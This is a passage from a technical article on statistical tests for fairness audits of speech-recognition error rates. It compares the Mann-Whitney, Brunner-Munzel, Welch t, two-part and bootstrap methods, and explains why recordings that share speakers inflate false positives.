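This happens because a member of a very variable group tends to lie either above or below nearly everyone in the other group. The estimated index then depends mainly on how many members of the variable group happen to fall on each side. If that group is small, the estimate fluctuates more than the relabelling calculation allows for. The left-hand column covers audits that compare a small minority group with a large majority and find the system more erratic for the minority.

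### The Brunner-Munzel test

Edgar Brunner and Ullrich Munzel published a test in 2000 that keeps the probabilistic index but drops the assumption of identical distributions. It stands in roughly the same relation to the Mann-Whitney test as the Welch t-test does to the older t-test that assumes equal variances. Neubert and Brunner (2007), in *A studentized permutation test for the non-parametric Behrens–Fisher problem*, give the formula in terms of ranks. It is equivalent to

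T = (p̂ − 0.5) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

where p̂ is the estimated probabilistic index and n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes. To get s₁², the auditor takes each person in group 1, finds the share of group 2 with a lower error rate (ties counting half), and calculates the variance of these shares. The same calculation with the groups reversed gives s₂².

In the eight-against-eight example, seven members of A have lower rates than everyone in B, and the eighth has a higher rate than everyone in B. A's shares are seven zeros and a one, with a variance of 0.125. Every member of B has a higher rate than seven of the eight people in A, so all of B's shares are 0.875 and their variance is zero. The standard error is √(0.125/8) = 0.125, and T = (0.875 − 0.5)/0.125 = 3. Brunner and Munzel compare T with a t-distribution whose degrees of freedom come from a formula like Welch's. Here there are 7, because all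 the variation comes from one group of eight people. The p-value is 0.020, twice the Mann-Whitney test's 0.010.

Karch argues that psychologists should make the Brunner-Munzel test their default rank-based test, mainly because its false-positive rate approaches the threshold in large samples whenever both variances are finite, the same condition that the Welch test needs. The Mann-Whitney test's false-positive rate can stay too high at any sample size. In Karch's simulations with a threshold of 0.05, the Brunner-Munzel test's false-positive rate never exceeded 6%, and it stayed between 4.9% and 5.2% when the first group had at least 50 people. The Mann-Whitney test's rate fell outside the range of 4% to 6% in about a sixth of the conditions, and it still ranged from 3.2% to 10.2% when the first group had 150 people.

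Karch found that when the Mann-Whitney test's assumptions held, its power differed from the Brunner-Munzel test's by only 1.4 percentage points on average. The exception was skewed data with unequal group sizes, where the Mann-Whitney test had up to 10 points more power. Many audits have such data, but many also meet the condition under which the Mann-Whitney test's p-values go wrong, and an auditor can't count extra power as a benefit if some of it may consist of false positives. The Brunner-Munzel test seems the better default for an audit that compares ranks, but few researchers use it. Karch searched for articles from 2015 to 2020 in journals with "psychology" in their titles and found 3,350 that mentioned Mann-Whitney and two that mentioned Brunner-Munzel.

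The t-distribution is only an approximation, and it makes the test declare too many results significant when groups are small. With 15 people in one group and 7 in a more variable one, Neubert and Brunner measured a false-positive rate of 5.9%. They propose a permutation version, which compares the real T with the values of T from many random relabellings. In the same setting, its false-positive rate was 5.3% and its power was almost the same. Relabelling works better here than in the Mann-Whitney test because T already allows for the difference in variance. Karch recommends the permutation version whenever a computer can go through all the relabellings, and the t-distribution otherwise. He considers the t-distribution a reasonable approximation once each group has at least ten people.

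The formula can also fail when groups are small. If everyone in one group has a higher rate than everyone in the other, both variances are zero and calculating T requires dividing by zero. Neubert and Brunner substituted the smallest positive variance that the data could produce. An auditor who gets an infinite T or an error message should check for this complete separation before looking for a bug.

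Schüürhuis, Konietschke and Brunner (2025), in *A New Approach to the Nonparametric Behrens-Fisher Problem with Compatible Confidence Intervals*, identify two further problems with the Brunner-Munzel test. Its excess of false positives is greater at strict thresholds such as 0.005, which auditors often need when they compare many groups, and its confidence interval can extend past 1. In an example with ten observations in one group and seven in the other, the index was 0.8, the p-value was 0.024 and the interval ran from 0.55 to 1.05. Their replacement test uses an unbiased estimate of the variance and compares it with the largest variance mathematically possible for a given index. In their simulations, it controlled false positives better than the Brunner-Munzel test, with comparable power. Its intervals always stay between 0 and 1.

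None of these corrections turns a rank test into a test of means. In Fagerland's strongly skewed gamma example, the index was 0.56, so even a perfectly calibrated test of the index should give a significant result in a large sample. Fagerland left the Brunner-Munzel test out of his simulations partly because it had performed much like the Mann-Whitney test in a 2009 study he did with Leiv Sandvik.

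### Mean or probabilistic index?

The choice of test should depend on the quantity the auditor cares about. Karch gives an example in which 90% of patients in a therapy group do not improve and 10% improve by 20 points, while everyone in a control group improves by 1 point. The therapy group has the higher mean improvement, 2 points against 1, but if we pair each therapy patient with each control patient, the control patient improves more in 90% of pairs. If the points were errors, the therapy group would contain a small minority for whom the system fails badly, yet a rank-based test would indicate that this group was better served.

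The best argument for the mean is that it counts those failures in full. A group's mean multiplied by its size is the total of its members' error rates, so a few ruined transcripts can outweigh many slightly better ones. The probabilistic index can miss this because it depends only on the order of the rates. The mean gap is also in percentage points, so a developer can compare it with a tolerance or with the gap in last year's version.

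Using the mean to compare harm assumes that a rise from 60% to 70% is as bad as a rise from 0% to 10%, although a transcript with 60% errors may already be useless. If the auditor decides that all rates above some ceiling are equally bad and caps them there, any ceiling below 64% makes group B's mean the higher one in the example. Karch's paper shows a similar problem with a four-step scale of improvement. He gave 10,000 imaginary patients in each group scores from 1 to 4, and the t-test produced a p-value above 0.999. When he changed the lowest score from 1 to 0, the p-value fell to 0.005. The Mann-Whitney result was the same both times.

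The best argument for the index is that it requires only that a higher error rate is worse, so an auditor who can't defend a particular scale of harm doesn't have to invent one. It also detects a disadvantage shared by most of a group, which a comparison of means can miss because of one extreme person in the other group. Seven of the eight people in group A have lower rates than anybody in B, which the means of 12.25% and 11.5% don't show.

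Karch also argues for the index on the grounds that a patient choosing a treatment wants the one with the higher chance of a better result. That reason doesn't apply to audits of demographic groups, because people don't choose their group. The index also doesn't measure the size of a disadvantage. If everyone in A had a rate between 5.0% and 5.4% and everyone in B had one between 5.5% and 5.9%, the index would be 1, its maximum, even though B's range would be only half a percentage point higher.

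For an audit concerned with harm, the mean per-person error rate seems the better main measure, with a Welch t-test and a confidence interval for the gap between groups. If the auditor thinks harm levels off at high error rates, they should set a ceiling in advance and justify it. The probabilistic index is also worth reporting, with its own confidence interval. Fay and Malinovsky (2018), in *Confidence intervals of the Mann-Whitney parameter*, point out that researchers rarely report an effect estimate with this test, so readers have to guess what the p-value refers to.

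When the mean and the index disagree, counting the people above a few fixed error rates usually shows why. In the example, an auditor could report that one person in eight in group A has an error rate above 50%, compared with nobody in group B, and that everyone in group B has a rate of at least 8%, compared with one person in group A.

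## When is a rank test better than a t-test at finding a gap?

The Mann-Whitney test and the t-test test different hypotheses, but they often find a gap in the same direction, and an auditor may then prefer whichever needs fewer people. Textbooks commonly recommend rank tests for skewed data. The best-known figures behind that advice assume that the two groups' distributions are identical except that one is shifted by a fixed amount. When the gap takes another form, either test can need several times as many people as the other.

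### Relative efficiency

The relative efficiency of two tests is the ratio of the sample sizes they need to reach the same power. If a t-test needs 100 people to reach 80% power and a rank test needs 50, the rank test's relative efficiency is 2. The ratio depends on the size of the gap and the desired power, so statisticians usually quote its limit as the groups grow and the gap shrinks. The gap has to shrink because otherwise both tests would approach 100% power. E. J. G. Pitman proposed this measure, the asymptotic relative efficiency, in lecture notes for a course at Columbia University in 1948–49.

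For a pure shift, the derivation in Breheny's lecture slides, *Relative efficiency*, gives the rank test's efficiency relative to the t-test as

12σ²(∫f²)²

where f is the density of error rates within a group and σ is their standard deviation. The integral measures how crowded the rates are. If every rate in group B rises by a small amount θ, the probabilistic index rises by θ∫f², because crowded people change places quickly. The t-test depends on θ/σ instead. Ranks therefore do well when most people have similar rates and a few distant ones inflate σ. For an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, σ is 1 and the integral is 1/2, so the efficiency is 12 × 1/4 = 3.

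| Distribution | Shape | Efficiency of ranks relative to the t-test |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Bell curve | 0.955 |
| Uniform | Flat | 1 |
| Laplace | Sharp peak, long tails on both sides | 1.5 |
| Exponential | Most values near zero, long upper tail | 3 |
| Cauchy | Tails so long that the variance is infinite | Infinite |

Hodges and Lehmann (1956), in *The Efficiency of Some Nonparametric Competitors of the t-Test*, proved that the rank test's asymptotic efficiency relative to the t-test never falls below 0.864 for any continuous distribution. Hallin, Swan and Verdebout (2013), in *On Hodges and Lehmann's "6/π Result"*, note that one distribution reaches this minimum and that there is no maximum. Choosing the rank test therefore wastes at most 13.6% of the sample, and there is no limit to how much it can save. Hallin, Swan and Verdebout add that the result surprised statisticians in the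 late 1950s, many of whom had regarded rank tests as convenient but weak.

*Nonparametric and Parametric Power*, from the University of Virginia Library, compares the t-test with the rank test in simulations of 25 to 250 people per group, drawing 5,000 samples for each setting. On normal data, the t-test's power was higher by 0.9 percentage points on average and never by more than 2.4. On exponential data with a shift, the rank test's power was higher by 14 points on average and by as much as 38.

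### Gaps that are not shifts

Error rates rarely differ between groups by a pure shift, because adding the same amount to everyone's rate would leave nobody in the worse-served group with a perfect transcript. More often, that group's rates are multiplied, so rates near zero barely change and high rates rise a lot, or the system fails outright for a few people in the group.

Emerson (2011), in *Some Observations on the Wilcoxon Rank Sum Test*, simulated several kinds of gap with 100 people per group and compared the rank test with the Welch t-test. He defined relative efficiency as the number of people per group the t-test would need to match the rank test, divided by 100.

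| How group B differs from group A | Power of rank test | Power of t-test | Relative efficiency of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential data, every rate higher by 30% of the average | 90% | 58% | 2.25 |
| Exponential data, every rate about 1.4 times as high | 58% | 69% | 0.77 |
| Lognormal data, every rate about 1.4 times as high | 55% | 37% | 1.65 |
| Normal data, one person in eight higher by six standard deviations | 12% | 80% | 0.08 |

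The first two rows use the same skewed distribution, but the rank test has a large advantage in the first and a disadvantage in the second. Shifting exponential data empties the crowded range just above zero, which has a large effect on the ranks. Multiplying the data barely moves values near zero and stretches the upper tail, which affects the mean more than the ranks. Rochon, Gondan and Kieser (2012), in *To test or not to test*, found the same disadvantage in exponential data where one group's mean was twice the other's. With 30 people per group, the rank test had 61% power and the t-test 72%.

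Lognormal data (data whose logarithms follow a normal curve) have a heavier tail, and the rank test keeps its advantage on them even when one group's values are a constant multiple of the other's. For small gaps, its efficiency relative to the t-test is (3/π)(e^(s²) − 1)/s², where s is the standard deviation of the logarithms. This is 1.64 for Emerson's s of 1.

Speech recognition data have a smaller s. The median and upper percentiles that Katkov and Liotta reported fit a lognormal curve closely, with s about 0.66 for Common Voice and 0.49 for LibriSpeech. For these values, the formula gives relative efficiencies of about 1.2 and 1.08. If a system makes proportionally more errors for everyone in one group, a rank test on data like these should need perhaps 7% to 17% fewer people than a t-test. This gain is modest, far below the factor of 3. It would be larger if the last 1% of people had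 rates beyond what the curve predicts, which can't be determined from percentiles.

The last row of Emerson's table is the most worrying for audits. He simulated a drug that helps only some patients, but a speech system that fails one person in eight produces the same pattern. The rank test's power stayed at about 12% however large the effect on the affected people became, because someone who already has the highest rate in the sample can't rise any further in the ranking.

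### Noether's formula and rare failures

Gottfried Noether published a formula in 1987 for the number of people a Mann-Whitney test needs. It takes the probabilistic index p that the auditor wants to detect and the fraction c of the sample that belongs to one of the groups:

N = (z₁ + z₂)² / (12c(1 − c)(p − 0.5)²)

N is the total sample size for both groups. For a two-sided threshold of 0.05 and 80% power, z₁ is 1.96 and z₂ is 0.84. Equal groups maximize c(1 − c). If one group is instead ten times the size of the other, N triples.

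Suppose that people in group A have an average error rate of 5%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. Group B is the same, except that the system fails for one person in ten, giving them a 100% error rate. A random member of B has a higher rate than a random member of A half the time if the system works for them and always if it fails, so the index is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55. Noether's formula gives a required sample of 7.85/(3 × 0.05²), or about 1,050 people in all.

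The means differ much more clearly. Group B's mean is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 100 = 14.5%, which is 9.5 points above group A's. Its variance is 0.9 × 25 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 95² ≈ 835, compared with 25 in group A. The usual sample-size formula for comparing means with unequal variances gives 7.85 × (835 + 25)/9.5², or about 75 people per group and 150 in all. With 75 people in group B, seven or eight would typically have failed transcripts, and the t-test usually gives a significant result if at least five do. The Mann-Whitney test on the same 150 people would have about 18% power.

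In this case the t-test is roughly equivalent to counting failures. An auditor who decided in advance to compare the share of people above a 50% error rate would need about 140 people, nearly the same number as for the t-test.

A small change to the example reverses the result. Let the system fail one person in ten in both groups, and let it make 60% more errors for everyone else in group B, so that their average is 8% instead of 5%. If the rates of the people it doesn't fail follow exponential curves, the two tests need these numbers:

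| Where the gap lies | Gap in means | Probabilistic index | People needed, rank test | People needed, t-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures occur only in group B | 9.5 points | 0.55 | 1,050 | 150 |
| Failures occur equally in both groups, and everyone else in B does worse | 2.7 points | 0.59 | 300 | 3,600 |

Failures that are equally common in both groups add noise to the t-test, and ranking limits that noise. An auditor who doesn't know which pattern of errors to expect can't choose the more powerful test in advance. This is another reason to choose the test by the kind of harm that matters and then recruit enough people for it.

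Noether's formula is an approximation that is most accurate for small gaps. Shieh, Jan and Randles (2006), in *On power and sample size determinations for the Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney test*, compared it with a more exact calculation for shifted distributions, using a one-sided threshold of 0.05 and 90% power. For normal data with equal group sizes and a gap of 0.3 standard deviations, the required sample was 406 people by Noether's formula and 400 by the more exact calculation. For a gap of 1.5 standard deviations, the figures were 24 and 18.

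The formula can also underestimate the number of people needed when the data are skewed and the groups differ in size. For exponential data with a gap of 0.3 standard deviations and one group three times as large as the other, it gives 228 whichever group is better served. The more exact figure is 240 if the smaller group is better served and 204 if it is worse served. When the concern is that a minority does worse, the formula therefore gives a larger sample than needed.

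A larger danger is putting an unreliable estimate of p into the sample-size formula. The CBU statistics Wiki, a help site for researchers in Cambridge, works through a pilot study with four people in one group and five in the other. The pilot's estimate of p is 0.25, for which the formula gives a total sample of 42 people. With only nine people in the pilot, the population value could easily be 0.4, and detecting that would take more than 260 people.

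### How large must a sample be before the t-test is reliable?

A test's power matters only if its false positive rate is under control. The rank test controls this rate whenever the two groups have identical distributions. Published estimates of the sample size the t-test needs to do so on skewed data range from about ten people per group to several thousand, mainly because they refer to different situations.

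Rochon and colleagues drew both groups from the same exponential distribution, with 10 to 50 people per group. The false-positive rate was between 4.5% and 4.8% for the t-test and between 4.8% and 5.3% for the rank test. The groups were equally large and equally skewed, so the skew mostly cancelled out. Fagerland considers the t-test robust even to heavy skew once a study has 200 people.

At the high end, *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (2014) puts the requirement at 5,000 observations for exponential data and calls the common rule of 30 inadequate. Its standard is much stricter. A two-sided test at 0.05 should go wrong 2.5% of the time in each direction, and the author wants each side to be within a tenth of that, between 2.25% and 2.75%. Skew raises the errors on one side and lowers them on the other, so the total can look fine while both halves are off. The imbalance shrinks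 only with the square root of the sample size. *Beyond Normality* (2025) expresses this as a minimum sample size for online experiments,

N = (a₁/ε)²

where ε is the error that the analyst will tolerate in each tail and a₁ is larger for more skewed data. Halving the tolerated error quadruples the sample. For some measures on a streaming platform, such as the number of fans a streamer gains, the minimum reaches hundreds of millions.

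Error rates are much less skewed than that. The lognormal curves that fit Common Voice and LibriSpeech have a skewness of about 2.6 and 1.7, and the exponential distribution has a skewness of 2, so exponential results are a fair guide. For 50 people from a minority and 500 from a majority, both with exponential error rates, a standard first-order correction for skewness gives false positive rates of about 4.5% in one direction and 0.5% in the other. The total is still about 5%, but most of the false positives would suggest that the minority is better served, and the t-test would be less likely to detect a real disadvantage for the minority. This happens because a few very high error rates in the small group raise both its mean and its variance.

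A Welch t-test is reasonable with about ten or more people per group if the groups are similar in size and their distributions have similar shapes. If one group is much smaller, it should have at least 50 people, and the auditor should preferably use one of the skewness corrections described below.

Error rates from short recordings can take only a few values. Fagerland, Sandvik and Mowinckel (2011), in *Parametric methods outperformed non-parametric methods in comparisons of discrete numerical variables*, simulated whole-number outcomes starting at 0, with three to six possible values. They used six distribution shapes, including a skewed and a U-shaped one, and group sizes from 10 against 10 to 100 against 100, with several unequal pairs such as 100 against 10. The Welch test performed well in almost every situation, as did the Brunner-Munzel test except with ten people per group. This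 suggests that having few possible values is not by itself a reason to abandon means.

### When many people have no errors

Accurate systems now transcribe many people perfectly, so many error rates are tied at zero, at the bottom of the ranking. Statisticians call such data semicontinuous, meaning that they combine many zeros with a continuous range of positive values. *The variable selection of two-part regression model for semicontinuous data* describes two-part models as the most common way to analyze them.

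A two-part test checks whether the groups differ in their share of zeros and, separately, whether their non-zero values differ. *Application of Two-Part Statistics for Comparison of Sequence Variant Counts*, a paper on genetic data, takes one z value from a comparison of the two shares and another from a rank test on the non-zero values. It adds the squares of these z values and compares the sum with a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom.

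The two-part test helps most when one group has more perfect transcripts but higher error rates among the rest. Suppose there are 100 people in each group. In group A, 60 have perfect transcripts and the other 40 average a 10% error rate. In group B, 70 have perfect transcripts and the other 30 average 20%. Among people with errors, a member of B does worse than a member of A 80% of the time. Group B has the higher mean, 6% against 4%. The probabilistic index for everyone together is 0.486, and the Mann-Whitney p-value is about 0.7. In the two-part test, the shares of zeros give z ≈ 1.5 and the non-zero rates give z ≈ 4.3. Their squares sum to about 20, which gives a p-value below 0.0001.

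*Assessment and Selection of Competing Models for Zero-Inflated Microbiome Data* reports simulations of this kind for counts of bacteria. Methods that treated all the values together (single-part methods) had little power when the group with more zeros also had higher positive counts. They also did worse than two-part models when the groups had the same share of zeros and differed only in the positive counts, if at least half of the observations were structural zeros (zeros from a separate process that always produces zero). When the group with more zeros had lower positive counts, some single-part methods did as well as two-part models, but the rank test did worse if the share of zeros was large.

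Two-part tests also seem to control false positives in small samples. *Two-part permutation tests for DNA methylation and microarray data* reports a false positive rate of 4.9% with ten observations per group, 30% of them zeros.

However, squaring discards the direction of each difference, so a significant result shows that the groups differ somewhere but not which one the system serves worse. An auditor should report both parts with their directions, along with the overall mean, which shows whether a few more perfect transcripts make up for worse failures.

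The share of zeros also depends on how much each person said. If a system gets 2% of words wrong at random, someone who reads ten words has an 82% chance of a perfect transcript, compared with 2% for someone who reads 200 words. If one group made shorter recordings, it will have more zeros even if the system treats both groups identically. The mean isn't affected, because the expected error rate is 2% in both cases. A two-part test is safe only when people in both groups recorded similar amounts of speech.

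### Testing for normality first

Many researchers choose between a t-test and the Mann-Whitney test by first running a Shapiro-Wilk test, which checks whether a sample looks as if it came from a normal distribution. They use the t-test if the result is not significant and the Mann-Whitney test if it is. Raes and colleagues, whose fairness audit a later section covers, also chose their tests by a normality check.

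According to Fagerland, the *New England Journal of Medicine* told its authors to use nonparametric methods for data that are not normal, whatever the sample size. Between 1978–79 and 2004–05, the share of its articles using these methods rose from 11% to 27%, while the share using t-tests fell from 44% to 26%. Over roughly the same years, t-tests were becoming safer for such data because medical studies were growing. The median sample in *The Lancet* went from 33 people in 1972 to 3,116 in 2007.

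The Shapiro-Wilk test for normality often misses skew in small samples, where skew can distort a t-test, and reliably detects it in larger ones, where it matters less. In the simulations in *Testing for normality in regression models*, strongly skewed samples of ten passed the test 39% of the time, while samples of 50 never did. Researchers also tend to mistakenly run the test on raw data. Among 50 biology papers and 50 ecology papers from 2022 that used it, 90% and 70% respectively did so. Pooled raw data can look non-normal just because the groups have different means, so the test should use each person's distance from their own group's mean.

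Rochon and colleagues measured how checking for normality first affects the t-test's false-positive rate. They drew pairs of samples from the same exponential distribution and kept those in which both samples passed the Shapiro-Wilk test at 0.05. Among these pairs, the t-test's false-positive rate was 7.9% with 10 people per group, 15.3% with 30 and 18.8% with 50. Without the check, it was below 5% at all three sizes. When they instead applied the check to the combined distances from the group means, the rate among pairs that passed was 61% with 30 people per group. An exponential sample looks normal only if it is unusual, for example because it lacks the high values the distribution normally produces, and the t-test behaves unpredictably on such samples.

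The false-positive rate of the whole procedure, however, stayed between 4.7% and 5.6% in every setting. Larger exponential samples rarely pass the check, so the badly distorted t-tests are rarely run and the rank test is used for nearly all of the data. Rochon and colleagues conclude that the check is formally wrong but mostly harmless, and at worst unnecessary.

That reassurance covers only groups with identical distributions. In an audit, the groups can have the same mean but different spreads, and if the data are skewed, the normality check then selects the rank test, which reacts to differences in spread. In Fagerland's simulations with 1,000 people per group, a skewness of 3 and a 10% difference in standard deviation, switching from the t-test to the rank test would raise the rate of significant results from 5% to 99%.

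The normality check can also reduce power. With 50 people per group, drawn from exponential distributions with one mean twice the other, the t-test alone had 92% power. The procedure with the check had 84%, the same as the rank test alone. *Testing for normality in regression models* found much smaller differences, with the rank test about 3 percentage points ahead when the distances from the group means failed the check. That average covers many settings, including gaps too small for either test to find with 10 to 50 people per group.

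The most serious problem is that the hypothesis comes to depend on the sample. Two auditors who study the same system with different volunteers could test different things, one a gap in means and the other a probabilistic index, and both would describe the result as a test for a gap in error rates. Fagerland advises strongly against the practice. An auditor can instead check for skew in earlier data from the same system or a similar one and choose the test before collecting new recordings.

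### Other ways to compare means

If the mean is the right target but the t-distribution seems doubtful, an auditor can still compare means and calculate the p-value or interval another way. Three common methods are permutation tests, the bootstrap and gamma regression.

A permutation test relabels people at random, as the exact Mann-Whitney test does, but each time calculates the gap between the groups' mean error rates instead of U. The p-value is the share of relabellings with a gap at least as large as the real one. The test doesn't rely on a normal curve, so it works with very small groups.

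Extreme values still influence a permutation test on the means. In the earlier example, group A had rates of 1% to 7% and one of 70%, and group B had rates of 8% to 15%. The permutation p-value for the gap in means is 1. Whichever group contains the person at 70% must have the higher mean, and the real labels put the seven lowest rates alongside that person, so no relabelling gives a smaller gap. The Mann-Whitney p-value was 0.010. Both are exact calculations on the same relabellings, so the p-values differ only because one test compares means and the other compares ranks.

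Like the Mann-Whitney test, a permutation test on the gap in means gives too many false positives when a small group is more variable than a large one. Calculating the Welch t for every relabelling instead largely solves this in samples that are not too small.

The bootstrap estimates how much the gap would vary from sample to sample by treating the people in the audit as the population. The auditor draws a new group A of the same size from the original, with replacement, so some people appear more than once and others not at all. The auditor does the same for group B, calculates the gap in means, and repeats this a few thousand times. The range containing the middle 95% of these gaps is a 95% confidence interval, called the percentile interval. If it excludes zero, the gap is significant at roughly the 0.05 level.

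Goswami (2026), in *RIR-Mega-Speech*, used this method to measure how much echo harms speech recognition. On 1,500 clean recordings, the small version of Whisper had a WER of 5.20%, and 2,000 resamples gave an interval from 4.69% to 5.78%. The interval extends further above the estimate than below it, as expected with skewed data, whereas a t-interval is always symmetrical. Goswami resampled recordings, which suits a comparison of the same recordings with and without echo, but a demographic auditor has to resample people.

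The percentile interval still has about two thirds as much error from skew as the ordinary t-interval, according to *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*. The paper suggests the bootstrap t instead, which calculates a t value in every resample and uses the distribution of those values in place of the standard t distribution. This suits the audit with 50 people in one group and 500 in the other, because the resampled t values will be skewed and the interval will shift to allow for it.

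Resampling cannot add people who are missing from the sample. If a system fails one person in ten and the auditor recruits 20 people from the group, there is a 12% chance that the sample will contain no failures. Every resample will then contain none either, and the interval will be narrow and wrong. The t-test and the permutation test have the same weakness, but the bootstrap's thousands of repetitions can make the result look more reliable than it is.

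Gamma regression assumes that error rates follow a gamma distribution, a family of right-skewed curves that includes the exponential. It usually models the logarithm of the mean, so the result is a ratio, such as "the mean error rate is 1.4 times as high in group B". Zhang and colleagues used it for error rates in an audit described in a later section. With group membership as the only predictor, the fitted means equal the sample means, and the model changes only the estimate of their uncertainty. It assumes that the ratio of standard deviation to mean is the same in every group.

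If the assumed link between mean and spread holds, the gain in power can be considerable. In Emerson's simulations of exponential groups with different means, the rank test was 70% to 80% as efficient as the Welch t-test for most gaps. It was only about half as efficient as a test of means that used the control group's spread for both groups, which exploits the link in a similar way. If the assumption is false, the p-value is unreliable. In the rare-failure example, group A's standard deviation equals its mean and group B's is twice its mean, so the standard model would misjudge the uncertainty. Robust standard errors are a sensible precaution because they estimate the spread from the data instead of from the assumed link.

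A gamma distribution also can't produce a value of exactly zero, so the software will usually reject anyone with a perfect transcript. Adding a small constant to every rate is a poor solution because, on a logarithmic scale, the result can depend heavily on the constant. Alternatives include a two-part model, with a logistic regression for whether a person has any errors and a gamma regression for the rates of those who do, and the Tweedie distribution, which allows a spike at zero within a single model. *Tweedie distributions for fitting semicontinuous health care utilization cost data* compares the two on simulated medical costs. The Tweedie model fitted better when fewer than 20% of people had zero costs and the two parts were strongly correlated, and two-part models began to do better above 20%. The comparison covered fit and prediction but not power to detect a gap between groups, so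 it offers only loose guidance for an audit.

For a plain comparison of two groups, a Welch t-test makes fewer assumptions than gamma regression. The auditor can back it up with a permutation test when the groups are small, or a bootstrap t interval when they are very unequal. Gamma regression becomes more useful when the auditor also has to account for other differences between the groups, such as age or recording equipment, because the model can include them as predictors.

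## What if recordings share speakers or the groups differ in other ways?

The tests so far assume that each person has one error rate and that people are independent of one another. But most speech collections contain dozens of short recordings per speaker, and many studies calculate a word error rate for each recording and test those rates. Twenty people can then count as a thousand independent observations.

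### Fifty recordings are not fifty people

If each person in the eight-against-eight example makes ten recordings, and that person's error rate is the same in all ten, the auditor learns nothing new about either population, and the probabilistic index is still 0.875. But a Mann-Whitney test on the 160 recordings gives z ≈ −8.2 instead of −2.5, and the p-value falls from 0.01 to less than one in a trillion.

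A test on recordings goes wrong because it assumes that every way of labelling 80 of the 160 recordings "A" is equally likely, about 9 × 10⁴⁶ ways in all. Each person belongs to one group, so all ten of their recordings must carry the same label, and only the original 12,870 relabellings meet that condition. The test therefore compares the real data mostly with arrangements that could not have occurred, and nearly all of these mix the two groups more evenly than assigning whole people to groups would.

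Switching from a t-test to a rank-based test doesn't help when recordings share speakers, because both tests assume the recordings are independent. Ranking only limits the influence of extreme values. If a speaker has fifty recordings and the system handles their speech badly, all fifty will have high ranks, just as they would have high error rates.

How much damage this does depends on the number of recordings per person, m, and on the correlation ρ between two recordings of the same person. The variance of a group's average is larger than the test assumes by a factor of

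1 + (m − 1)ρ

The same factor applies approximately to the Mann-Whitney test if ρ is the correlation between the ranks of recordings from the same person. Even a weak correlation matters when each person has many recordings. With 50 recordings per person and a ρ of 0.1, the variance is 5.9 times what the test assumes, and a test with a threshold of 0.05 gives a false positive about 42% of the time.

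Liu, Veliche and Peng (2021) simulated this situation in *Model-Based Approach for Measuring the Fairness in ASR*, using two groups with equal true word error rates. Each group had 5,000 ten-word recordings, divided evenly among 100 or 500 speakers. Speakers' error rates varied with a standard deviation of 0.2 or 0.4 on a logarithmic scale. At 0.4, a speaker one standard deviation above the average has about 1.5 times as many errors as a typical one. They ran each setting 1,000 times and compared a bootstrap that ignored speakers with a mixed-effects Poisson model, which a later subsection explains. The column of expected rates comes from the formula above.

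| Speakers per group | Speaker standard deviation | False positives, bootstrap ignoring speakers | Expected from the formula | False positives, mixed-effects model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.2 | 8.0% | 7% | 4.8% |
| 500 | 0.4 | 14.9% | 14% | 4.5% |
| 100 | 0.2 | 16.6% | 17% | 5.0% |
| 100 | 0.4 | 42.6% | 39% | 5.2% |

In the last row, the correlation between two recordings of one speaker is only about 0.09. Recording the same 100 people ten times as often would raise the expected false-positive rate to about 77%.

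The simulation did not include a rank test, but Du and colleagues tried one on data with the same structure, many cells from each of a few patients. They took protein measurements from children with leukaemia and healthy children and randomly shuffled the labels "patient" and "healthy" 100 times, so any difference a test detected was a false positive. A rank-sum test that treated each cell as independent had an extremely inflated false-positive rate. A rank-sum test on one summary value per child gave fewer false positives than its threshold allowed.

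### Opposite gender gaps in LibriSpeech

Ignoring speakers can also produce contradictory findings on real speech. Liu and colleagues compared a speech recogniser's errors on men and women in the two standard test sets of LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings. Test-Clean has 2,620 recordings from 40 speakers, and Test-Other has 2,939 from 33.

| Test set | Men's WER divided by women's, ignoring speakers | The same ratio, mixed-effects model |
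|---|---|---|
| Test-Clean | 0.86 (0.76 to 0.97) | 0.88 (0.67 to 1.14) |
| Test-Other | 1.34 (1.23 to 1.46) | 1.28 (0.93 to 1.76) |

The brackets hold 95% confidence intervals, and a ratio of 1 means no gap. An analyst who ignored the fact that recordings share speakers would conclude that the system serves women significantly worse on Test-Clean and men significantly worse on Test-Other. The mixed-effects model gives similar ratios, but its intervals are wide enough to include 1, as they should be with about 20 speakers of each gender.

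*Measuring Fairness in Large Audio Language Models via Semantic-Aware Bias Estimation* (Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison with Qwen2-Audio, a language model that accepts speech. Men again had the lower error rate on Test-Clean (a ratio of 0.72) and the higher one on Test-Other (1.16). Both gaps were significant only when the analysis left out speaker effects. The two studies' agreement is weak evidence about gender because both used the same 73 readers. If a few of the women in Test-Clean are hard to understand, every recogniser will tend to do worse on the women in that set.

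Having many recordings does not remove the problem of shared speakers. The same team's collection of voice commands has 17,783 recordings but only 95 speakers. When the analysis ignored speakers, the interval for the gender ratio ran from 0.99 to 1.20, just short of significance. Including speaker effects widened it to 0.78 to 1.72, about four times as wide on a logarithmic scale.

### Keeping each person's recordings together

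The simplest remedy is to calculate one error rate per person from their total errors and total words, and run the Welch, Mann-Whitney or Brunner-Munzel test on those rates. This loses little information, since further recordings of the same people add little about the group.

The amount each person says still matters for a rank test, because people who record less are more likely to have a perfect transcript. If a system gets 5% of words wrong for everyone, but people in group A read 20 words each and people in group B read 200, the probabilistic index is 0.54, so the system appears to serve B worse. An auditor who wants to compare ranks should therefore collect similar amounts of speech from people in both groups.

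Errors from different speakers can also be dependent. Two speakers in one conversation share a topic and a room, and Liu and Peng (2019) point out in *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap* that errors can be correlated when recordings cover the same topic. In such cases the unit of analysis should be the conversation or the household.

Some rank tests allow several recordings per person. Jiang, He and colleagues (2017) describe and implement the two main families in *Wilcoxon Rank-Based Tests for Clustered Data with R Package clusrank*. Rosner, Glynn and Lee's test ranks all the recordings together, adds up the ranks within each person, and then shuffles group labels between people instead of recordings. It only exchanges labels between people with the same number of recordings, so if everyone with twelve recordings is in group A, the test ignores them. It also assumes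 that recordings of one person are equally correlated in both groups, and it gives more weight to people who recorded more.

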